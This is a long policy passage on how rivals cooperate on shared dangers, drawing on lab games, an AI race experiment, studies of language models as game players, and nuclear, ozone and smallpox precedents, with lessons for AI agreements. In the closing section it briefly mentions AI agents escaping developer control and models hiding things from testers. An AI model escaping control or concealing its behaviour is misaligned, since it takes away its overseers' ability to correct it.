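If the group knows that it needs 150 chips, the game is a stag hunt. When each player buys all ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, each spends €6 and gets back €7.50. A player who then bought one chip fewer would save €0.95 but lose €15, so nobody wants to drop out.

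If the number needed could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 that every chip pays, the buyer gets back €0.20 for €1. The ten players together would get back €2, so each wants the others to buy, and the game is now a prisoner's dilemma.

Their follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the width of the range. Hurlstone and colleagues report results for ten groups at each width. The middle column follows from the payoffs and applies to a group that has already reached the bottom of the range.

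| Chips needed | What one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Up to €15.05 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | About €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | About €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | About €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | About €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not restore cooperation in any group. Cooperation returned only when a chip was worth more to its buyer than it cost, as the theory predicted.

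Better information may arrive after the parties have got used to not cooperating. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people in groups of six, using a game much like Milinski and colleagues'. Some groups knew that the target was $120, and the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an early warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 did not help, while narrowing it to between $108 and $132 increased cooperation and made disaster less likely, but not reliably.

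These results are discouraging for AI, because nobody can say to within 10% how capable a system has to be before its developer loses control of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, both firms know exactly where the safety line is. Research that located the danger point would be a shared safety good, but a moderate improvement in the estimate might not change anyone's behaviour. Warnings can still be useful before then, since Hurlstone and colleagues note that people contribute more when the danger point is uncertain than when there is none.

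Nearly all the players in these games were students or other people at a university, and they played for tens of euros or dollars. The experiments show how changing the rules alters behaviour when everything else stays the same. They can't show that cabinets or company boards would respond as strongly, since they have advisers, answer to voters or shareholders, and can negotiate for years.

### An AI race between paid volunteers

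The most direct test of racing behaviour is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026 by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Pairs of participants acted as rival companies and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it forward one and a half.

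In each round, the players earned 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players got 50 each.

Choosing Unsafe created a risk of a setback that wiped out all of a player's earnings from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 that was fixed for the whole race. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback.

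Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 0.6. If both players always choose Safe, each earns 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, or 59. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player earns 8 + 2.4 = 10.4 from the rounds, finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, for a total of 110.4. The chance of a setback is 0.6 × 1/9, or 6.7%, so the player can expect about 103. The rival ends up with 8.6. The same calculation for the other levels of risk gives these expected earnings per player:

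| Nine-round race | Maximum risk 0.1 | Maximum risk 0.6 | Maximum risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One Unsafe round against a rival who always chooses Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At every level of risk, players are tempted to choose Unsafe for a single round. But if both keep choosing it, they do much worse than two Safe players at the two higher levels of risk and slightly better at 0.1, so a race at 0.1 isn't a bad outcome for the racers.

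Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered the prediction that players would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 0.9 than at 0.6. They found no clear difference. From the second round on, about 56% of choices were Unsafe at both levels. They also measured each player's willingness to take risks beforehand, using a choice between gambles, but it did not predict how often the player chose Unsafe. After seeing that players weren't behaving as their model predicted, they added a maximum risk of 0.1, and 64% of choices at that level were Unsafe.

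They then searched the data for other patterns, which is a good way to find hypotheses but also turns up coincidences. The clearest was that players responded to their rival's last move. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen it, holding constant the player's own last move, position in the race and other characteristics. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later, though this link was weaker when the analysis accounted for the rest of the race.

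The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The game's rules could also explain the result without fear. A loser can't suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up gains 1.4 a round by choosing Unsafe and risks nothing. By contrast, a lagging AI company that cut its safety work could still cause a disaster.

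In the experiment, a setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, which is the biggest difference from the catastrophes that worry governments. If a setback in the nine-round example wiped out both players' earnings, a player who chose Unsafe once would still expect to earn about 103, so the incentive to choose it would be unchanged. The careful rival, however, would face a 6.7% chance of losing everything because of that choice. Selfish players would therefore have more to gain from an agreement, but without one they would have no more reason to avoid the risk. The participants could not communicate or make agreements, so the experiment can't show whether they would have made one if allowed.

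### Language models as players

Researchers could run thousands of such races cheaply if language models behaved like people. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues tested whether they do by giving Domingos and Han's game to seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared 60 sequences of play from each model with those of 340 people.

Over the first five rounds, the people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but it often played differently. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. The people used all eleven, GPT-5-nano kept almost entirely to three mostly safe ones, and about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them.

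The models also followed instructions about their character closely. Telling a model that it was playing a bold risk-taker rather than a very cautious one raised its share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. The human players' willingness to gamble had almost no connection with how they played. A researcher who assigned personalities to models to simulate a varied group of executives would therefore mostly measure the effect of the instructions.

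Pham and colleagues also doubt that a plausible move shows a model understands the game. When they questioned one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Larger models may do much better, but Pham and colleagues didn't give them the same test. They treat the human results as a reference point and reject the idea that models can replace human participants.

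Studying models is more useful for learning how the models themselves will behave, for example as government advisers or negotiating agents. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as a defence minister deciding whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. An AI model wrote each scenario around one of six simple games. On average, the models chose the action that was best for both sides together 61% of the time. The figure was 47% in prisoner's dilemmas and 57% in stag hunts.

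In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the cooperative action 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Changes to the game, such as adding a mediator, improved outcomes by up to 31%. The scores are out of date because the developers have since released much stronger models, but the difference between models suggests that two governments could get opposite advice about the same agreement if they consulted different ones.

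### Role-play exercises

In a role-play exercise, people act as governments or companies while a facilitator describes how events unfold. It can include elements that a two-choice game leaves out, such as bargaining, secret projects, mergers and spying. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), by Ross Gruetzemacher and three colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about the future of AI, run over four years. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements, but these often came under strain. Cybersecurity was crucial, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game.

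These observations loosely support the theory, since the agreements that players thought worth making were also hard to keep. But the facilitators helped write the story, and a team that expects races to end badly may run a game in which they do. No comparison group played the same game under different rules, so the sessions can't show that a particular kind of inspection or penalty would have saved an agreement. Such exercises are more useful for finding possibilities that the players had overlooked than for estimating how likely those possibilities are.

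Language models are a poor substitute for experts here as well. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on many choices but differed considerably in the individual actions they took.

### What the public would support

Elected governments, unlike players in laboratory games, have to consider voters. In 2025 Gallup surveyed about 3,100 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington organisation concerned with technological competition. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Nearly as many thought it important that the United States have more advanced AI than other countries. Many Americans evidently want both safety rules and a lead in AI, and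 an agreement with China might force them to choose between the two.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults later that year. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it has a stake in the results. The wording of questions can also change answers substantially on a subject most people rarely think about.

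*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including the United States and China, and found that about three quarters wanted international laws on AI. Online surveys like this one miss people without internet access, and respondents in China may hesitate to criticise official policy. China's leaders also face no competitive elections, so they can ignore public opinion more easily.

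People who like the idea of international laws may still reject a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into their country's data centres or requires their country to give up a lead. A survey experiment could test this by describing an agreement between the United States and China to a large sample and varying its terms at random, so that some respondents read about mutual inspections and others about a promise without checks. The difference in support would show how much each term affects public backing for the agreement. It wouldn't show how people would react after a breach, when a rival appeared to be ahead and their own government was asking for permission to race.

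## How nuclear rivals shared safety technology

Nuclear weapons provide the closest historical evidence of what rival governments do when the danger is real and the secrets are worth stealing, which experiments and surveys cannot show. The United States and the Soviet Union prepared for war with each other for more than 40 years, but each also had reason to fear that the other might lose control of a weapon. They rejected some proposals to reduce that danger together and carried out others. In the 1990s the United States paid to protect the former Soviet arsenal.

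### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the UN General Assembly created a commission to work out how to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, American advisers guided by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer recommended an international authority with a near-monopoly on the materials and plants needed for bombs. They left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present American policy at the UN, added it to the plan.

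In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic work and license the rest. This would have simplified inspection, because any plant making bomb material outside the authority's control would be illegal, whatever its purpose. Baruch also wanted to stop the great powers from using their Security Council vetoes to block punishment for violations. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left too little time for long debates.

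The two sides disagreed most about the order of steps. Baruch wanted a working control system and agreed penalties in place before the United States stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over the rest of its knowledge. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. A press report from that month, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, describes a draft treaty under which countries would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, with measures to check compliance coming later.

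Each side's proposed order of steps made the other side take the first risk. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs and could judge for itself whether the controls were good enough. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any, while American troops were leaving Europe and Soviet troops were not. Splitting the deal into smaller steps, as Axelrod and Keohane recommended for such problems, would have helped only a little. The United States could have rebuilt its bombs, but some steps, such as explaining how to make one, were irreversible.

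Gromyko's best argument, in the record of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), was that the American insistence on finishing the control system first had already caused eight months of delay, and that a detailed system would inevitably take much longer. He also argued that since countries had managed to ban poison gas in war, they could ban atomic weapons too. But the gas treaty had no inspections, and it worked as well as it did largely because armies feared retaliation in kind, which a state that had given up its only atomic bombs could not have threatened.

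The commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from taking effect. A better order of steps would probably not have changed the outcome. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his cables, shows that the Soviet position did shift somewhat. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that it seemed to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. Forty years later, however, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. The Americans never considered concessions on the overall plan. Disagreement about who goes first can be a real obstacle, but it also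 gives a government that doesn't want an agreement a respectable excuse to reject it.

### A lock worth copying

By the early 1960s the United States had stationed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them with allied forces, and President Kennedy doubted that he controlled them all. His government responded with the permissive action link, a built-in lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. The dangers officials had in mind included "an ally seizing a weapon" and "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to the National Security Archive. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the devices for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands or on its way there, whether American or allied forces would use it (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962).

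In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, gave a speech at the University of Michigan about locks designed to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. He explained what they did and why the United States wanted them, so that Soviet officials could consider doing the same. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed as many Americans as an authorised one, and locks would not make Soviet weapons more destructive. In economic terms, the idea was a best-shot good, since the United States had already done the work and lost nothing when others copied it. The sharing involved no treaty or payment and required no inspections.

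McNaughton could be open about the locks because the first ones were simple. An electromechanical switch interrupted the arming circuit until someone entered a short number. A Soviet engineer who heard this could design a switch for a Soviet weapon without learning anything about how an American warhead worked. Later versions used codes of up to 12 digits, disabled the weapon after repeated wrong guesses and sat deep inside it, so that a thief could not simply wire around them. Explaining how to build in one of these later locks means discussing the warhead's design, and the recipient would have to reveal its own design to get useful advice.

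The Soviet Union later fitted code locks to many of its own weapons. It is hard to tell how much the American disclosure influenced this decision, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to fear disobedient officers.

Kennedy had halted the dispersal of nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there was a plan to install the locks, so the locks had the side effect of letting deployments resume. Opponents of sharing safety technology often argue more generally that a government that feels safer with its weapons may keep more of them ready to use.

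### Why the United States helped some countries and refused others

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined American decisions about sharing nuclear safety technology in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). The United States helped some countries and refused others, even though everyone gains when a nuclear state is less likely to suffer a theft or an accident. It told the Soviet Union about code locks in the early 1960s and helped Russia with warhead safety and security in the 1990s, but it refused to share its locks with China in the 1990s and with Pakistan around the turn of the century.

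| Country and period | Technology at issue | Ties between weapons scientists | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Simple code locks | Very few | Shared the idea |
| Russia, 1990s | Complex warhead safety and security | Close | Shared |
| China, 1990s | Complex locks | New and limited | Refused |
| Pakistan, about 1998 to 2003 | Complex locks | Almost none | Withheld the locks |

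The risk of being criticized at home for helping an enemy does not explain which countries Washington helped with the locks. McNaughton spoke when relations with Moscow were about as bad as they have ever been, whereas Pakistan became an American partner against al-Qaeda in 2001 and still did not get the locks. Washington instead gave Pakistan simpler help, such as fencing, detectors and training for guards.

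Another explanation is proliferation risk. Helping a state secure its bombs might teach it to make better ones, or reward it for having built them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear powers to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, and American lawyers worried that sharing locks with Pakistan would violate the treaty. This explanation fits Pakistan fairly well, but not China, which tested its first bomb in 1964 and is one of the five recognised powers.

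Ding argues that how scientists can share a safety technology depends on its complexity. Engineers can describe a simple device in words and let others work out the rest. A complex one also requires tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing something and cannot fully write down. They pass it on by working side by side, answering unexpected questions and noticing mistakes. These conversations can easily stray into secrets, so each scientist has to trust the other not to pry and has to know where to stop. Ding therefore expects complex safety technology to pass only between scientists who already have a working relationship, so a government that decides to share it during a crisis may have nobody able to do so.

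American and Chinese weapons scientists had little time to build such a relationship. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how scientific exchange resumed after the political opening of the early 1970s, with China a latecomer eager to learn. Siegfried Hecker ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory when it began working with its Chinese counterpart in the 1990s. That work stopped within a few years, after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

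Ding has only four cases, and they differ in more than the technology and the scientists' ties. Russia in the 1990s was poor, friendly and losing track of its nuclear material, which gave the United States an urgent reason to help. Fear of Chinese spying could explain why the United States refused to help China, even if tacit knowledge played no part. Scientists can also become friends only if their governments let them meet, so political will may explain both the trust and the sharing. Ding's argument better explains why governments that want to help may be unable to than why they want to help.

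### Measuring each other's explosions

The American and Russian scientists owed much of their relationship to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. In 1974 the two governments had agreed not to test weapons underground above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty remained unratified because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet tests from abroad. Seismologists estimated the size of an explosion from distant tremors, but the same explosion shakes the ground more in some kinds of rock than in others.

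The Americans preferred to run a cable down a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments above ground measure how quickly the cable shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so scientists can estimate the yield from that speed. But to use this method on a rival's test, they had to take their own equipment to the rival's test site.

In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Each side hosted the other's scientists and paid for its own teams and instruments. They also agreed on ways to block signals that could have revealed a bomb's design. The results were good enough for the two governments to write new inspection rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which came into force in 1990.

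The experiment ended because it had served its purpose. There was soon little testing left to regulate, since the Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992. But the contacts between scientists continued. In early 1992 Hecker and the heads of the Russian weapons laboratories visited each other, and their staff began joint projects soon afterwards. Scientists on both sides had first learned to work together on a narrow measurement problem, and neither government considered that work a gift to the other.

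### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went further by requiring each side to admit the other's inspectors for years. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. Each country also stationed inspectors beside a missile plant in the other to check what came out of the gate, and paid for their stay. The sensor that Coe and Vaynman describe limited what these inspectors could learn.

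The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, after 13 years. American intelligence officials later concluded that in the mid-2000s Russia had begun developing the missile that broke the treaty. Inspectors at the old plant might have missed it anyway, because Russia could have built it elsewhere. But the treaty had no on-site inspections for its last 18 years, until the United States withdrew over the violation.

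### Open Skies

At a summit in Geneva in 1955, Eisenhower proposed a simple form of inspection, known as Open Skies. The United States and the Soviet Union would give each other complete plans of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph them. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, explains why the idea failed within hours. Cheating would have been obvious, because a state could cheat only by refusing flights. But the Soviet Union already knew where most American bases were, while the United States knew little about the Soviet interior and could have used the photographs to choose targets. The day before he made the proposal, Eisenhower had told British allies that the United States would lose nothing by it.

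Eisenhower also wanted to win over world opinion. At lunch that day he discussed inspecting airfields and missile factories with Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, who agreed in principle. Eisenhower did not mention flights, and then announced the proposal publicly without warning the Soviet delegation. Nikita Khrushchev rejected it over dinner, saying it would only confirm the fragments of information that the two intelligence services already had. McDonnell thinks that Eisenhower was sincere and would have honoured the deal, but that the surprise made refusal more likely.

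The idea came back after the Cold War in a 1992 treaty that allowed its members, eventually 34 of them, to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another at short notice. By then, satellites had made much of the Soviet Union's old secrecy pointless, so Moscow had less to lose. The treaty limited the resolution of the cameras, and any member could get copies of the photographs. The photographs were therefore a club good, most valuable to small countries without their own satellites. The country making a flight usually paid for it.

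The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. It accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Russia's border with Georgia, and critics in Washington said that American satellites already supplied better pictures. Russia left in December 2021. The remaining members can still fly over one another, but not over the United States or Russia, whose forces the treaty was mainly about.

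### Paying to secure a former enemy's weapons

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread across four new states, and the guards sometimes went unpaid. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to allow up to $400 million from the defence budget for securing and dismantling the weapons, and American spending on this work eventually passed $10 billion. The money bought secure containers, safer railway wagons, fences, sensors and computer systems for tracking bomb material. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996.

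In Olson's terms, the United States was a privileged supplier of protection against loose weapons. The help also suited both sides because it secured or destroyed existing weapons without giving Russia new military capabilities.

The arrangement had depended on Russia's weakness, and it declined as Russia recovered. Russia could now afford its own guards, disliked having Americans at its sites and suspected them of spying. It let the main agreement lapse in 2013, though some projects continued under a narrower one. In late 2014, after its annexation of Crimea had badly damaged relations, it refused most of the remaining help.

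### When rivals cooperate, and how the habit wears out

McDonnell compares the failure of Open Skies with two other early attempts at cooperation. The Soviet Union and the United States observed a moratorium on nuclear tests from November 1958 to September 1961 while they negotiated a permanent ban. From 1964 to 1966 they settled a dispute over nuclear sharing in NATO. The United States gave up a planned allied nuclear force, the Soviet Union accepted the existing arrangements, and the deal opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

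McDonnell concludes from these cases that cooperation is more likely to start and to last when neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders care about the long term, and when cheating is hard to hide. All three conditions held when the moratorium began. American experts disagreed about which side it favoured, both governments wanted a lasting ban, and scientists believed that seismographs could detect nearly every test. By 1961 the Berlin crisis had made new tests look more valuable, each government was preparing to blame the other for a breakdown, and research had shown that tests were easier to conceal than scientists had thought. The United States then wanted more inspections on Soviet soil than Moscow would allow.

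Three cases cannot show which condition matters most, particularly since all three conditions changed together during the moratorium. But Open Skies shows that easy detection is not enough by itself. The cases fairly directly support McDonnell's advice to negotiate in private, involve few countries, define key terms early and keep the issue separate from other disputes. Like Coe and Vaynman, McDonnell also wants inspections that catch cheating in time without giving one side an intelligence advantage.

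McDonnell already thought in 2023 that near-term prospects for nuclear cooperation with Russia and China were very dim. While McDonnell asks what makes a single agreement work, Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a January brief for the Quincy Institute, describes the damage since the 2010s and how the loss of one agreement weakens the others. Russia helped negotiate the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme, but its cooperation faltered after the United States left the deal in 2018 and largely collapsed after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Because Russia now buys weapons from Iran and North Korea, it resists pressure on their nuclear programmes. It also suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026. China has refused to discuss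 limits while its arsenal grows.

Petrovics argues that cooperation is still in all three countries' interest. An arms race would cost the United States enormous sums and might lead American allies near Russia and China to build or host nuclear weapons. The brief recommends modest steps, such as restoring hotlines. It also suggests, less convincingly, that America's lead in AI could help persuade Russia and China to accept arms limits. A government that sees its AI lead as leverage in nuclear talks will be reluctant to accept limits on AI, and its rivals may respond by trying harder to catch up.

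The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has derailed government talks between China and the United States on nuclear security. Specialists from both countries still met in July 2026 at the training centre outside Beijing that the two governments opened together ten years earlier. Such meetings cannot commit a government to anything, but they preserve the relationships that Ding considers necessary for sharing complex technology.

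### What carries over to AI

McNaughton's speech is the most encouraging precedent. A simple safety measure can be shared with a rival without a treaty if it doesn't reveal secrets or make the rival stronger. Examples include a rule that two people must approve any copying of model weights and a procedure for shutting down an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control. Finding out whether a model is hiding something from its testers is more like fitting a modern lock, because it requires practised judgement and close access to the model. If Ding is right, developers and institutes that expect to need such help from each other have to start working together well before an emergency, perhaps on a narrow measurement problem like the one in 1988.

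In the nuclear cases, governments owned both the weapons and the secrets. Kennedy could order locks for a whole class of weapons in a short memorandum, and his officials could tell the Soviet Union about them. An American president who wanted to give China a safety technique developed by an AI company would have to learn about it and obtain it from the company, which might consider it a trade secret. But a company can publish a technique without asking a foreign ministry. American and Chinese AI researchers also attend many of the same conferences and read each other's papers, so they know each other's work far better than American and Soviet weapons scientists did in 1962.

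Counting is a bigger problem because a model is a file that can be copied. The 1987 treaty could rely on destroying intermediate-range missiles because they were large objects that came out of a factory gate, and crushing one left its owner with one fewer. If a developer deletes a dangerous model in front of inspectors, another copy may remain on a different computer. An AI treaty would therefore have to limit something scarcer, such as chips or the training runs that produce new models. Baruch proposed reserving dangerous work for a single authority, so that any other site would be suspicious in itself. That would also be difficult with AI, because a data centre that trains a forbidden model may look just like one that answers customers' questions.

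The American money of the 1990s has no obvious counterpart in AI. China can pay for its own security, and Congress is unlikely to fund protection for American companies' Chinese competitors. Each side paying its own way, as in the 1988 experiment, seems more realistic.

AI has also moved much faster than the diplomacy in these cases. Fourteen years passed between the signing of the test treaty and the experiment that made it enforceable, and 37 between Eisenhower's speech and the Open Skies Treaty. Kennedy's locks reached NATO sooner, but they also made it easier to deploy more weapons. A shared technique that makes AI models safer could similarly lead companies to give the models more dangerous work.

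## What ozone, aviation, finance and biological weapons agreements show

Private companies own most of AI, just as they made most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and run most of the world's airlines, ships and banks. Agreements in these fields had to change what companies did, so in that respect they are a closer comparison for AI than the nuclear cases.

### Ozone and a treaty worth keeping alone

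Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. As Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, American shoppers then cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency banned CFCs from all but essential sprays. European governments refused to follow. Britain earned export income from CFCs and listened closely to its main CFC producer, Imperial Chemical Industries.

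In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. Two years later, in September 1987, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. The United States had asked for a 95% cut and the Europeans for a freeze. The EPA's estimates from the time show why the Americans pushed so hard:

| EPA estimate | No controls | United States acts alone | Countries adopt the protocol |
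|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Cost to the United States (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Cutting its ozone-depleting emissions alone would have paid the United States back about 65 times over, mostly in skin cancer deaths avoided. That made it a privileged supplier in Olson's sense, a member of a group that gains enough from a shared good to provide it alone, but only for a while. Other countries' emissions were growing, so by 2100 American cuts alone would have prevented almost no ozone loss. The Montreal Protocol made the benefit last and more than doubled it at no extra cost to Americans.

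Sunstein concludes that this calculation largely explains the treaty, but allows that the EPA may have wanted the numbers to look good. A 2012 post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog disputes this explanation and credits officials in American agencies and the UN Environment Programme, who pushed for controls despite White House resistance. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because Sunstein also describes a divided administration in which a favourable study by the president's economic advisers settled the argument.

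The small number of CFC producers helped countries reach agreement on the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest, had told the Senate that the ozone theory was "purely speculative", but in 1986, as its work on substitutes progressed, it endorsed international limits. It stood to sell the substitutes, and it wanted as many countries as possible to join so that CFC production would not move abroad. The protocol's restrictions on trade with countries that had not joined served the same purpose.

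Poorer countries had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer and had caused little of the damage. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90% of its CFCs. The Montreal Protocol therefore let developing countries increase their use for ten years before they had to cut it. Richer countries later paid into a fund to help them, which Sunstein says began with $400 million.

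Governments agreed in 1990 to phase out the main CFCs, and every country has since ratified the Montreal Protocol. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a bulletin from the WMO, the UN's weather agency. Full recovery would then have taken almost 80 years, even though nearly every country kept to the treaty.

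The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which aimed to limit greenhouse gases, had almost none of these advantages. It set targets only for industrial countries, including a cut in United States emissions to 7% below their 1990 level, and had no trade penalties. Months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such agreement that exempted developing countries. One influential estimate put the cost to the United States at $325 billion, and some of the best-known analyses found that the country would lose even if everybody complied.

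Several countries that ratified the Kyoto Protocol had promised little. Russia's target was its 1990 level of emissions, but its emissions had already fallen to 70% of that by 1997 because its economy had shrunk. Germany promised an 8% cut and had already cut 10%, largely because East German industry had collapsed. Similarly, most signatories of the Helsinki Protocol had nearly made the sulphur cuts it required before they signed.

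Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied to Sunstein that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change, and that far more activities cause climate change than cause ozone loss. The second point matters for AI regardless of the first. A ban on one dangerous capability would affect a handful of frontier developers, as the Montreal Protocol affected a handful of chemical firms. Slowing AI in general would affect every business that relies on better models, which is closer to the situation under the Kyoto Protocol. The Montreal Protocol also suggests that a safer substitute the leading companies can sell may help an agreement more than another warning would.

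### Smallpox, and the weapon made from it

Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good, because a single infected country could reinfect all the others. Countries that had eliminated the disease still had to vaccinate. The United States, for example, was spending about $150 million a year to keep it out.

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox. The effort moved slowly, and there were still more than ten million cases a year in 1967. That year the organisation began an intensified campaign under an American doctor, D. A. Henderson. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States gave money, equipment and staff. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The intensified campaign cost roughly $300 million, about two thirds of which came from the infected countries.

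The superpowers could cooperate on eradicating smallpox in the middle of the Cold War because each saved money, neither gained an advantage over the other, and the vaccine dated from the eighteenth century, so sharing it revealed no secrets. The campaign also concentrated help on the countries that were struggling, which is the right approach for a weakest-link good. A comparable programme for AI would help the least secure developers protect their model weights, including developers in other countries. But health workers could stop once the virus was gone, while protection against a dangerous AI system would have to continue because somebody could still build one later.

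Soviet military laboratories, meanwhile, were growing smallpox as a weapon. Eradication made that weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating their people.

The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program while belonging to the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for use as weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by joining.

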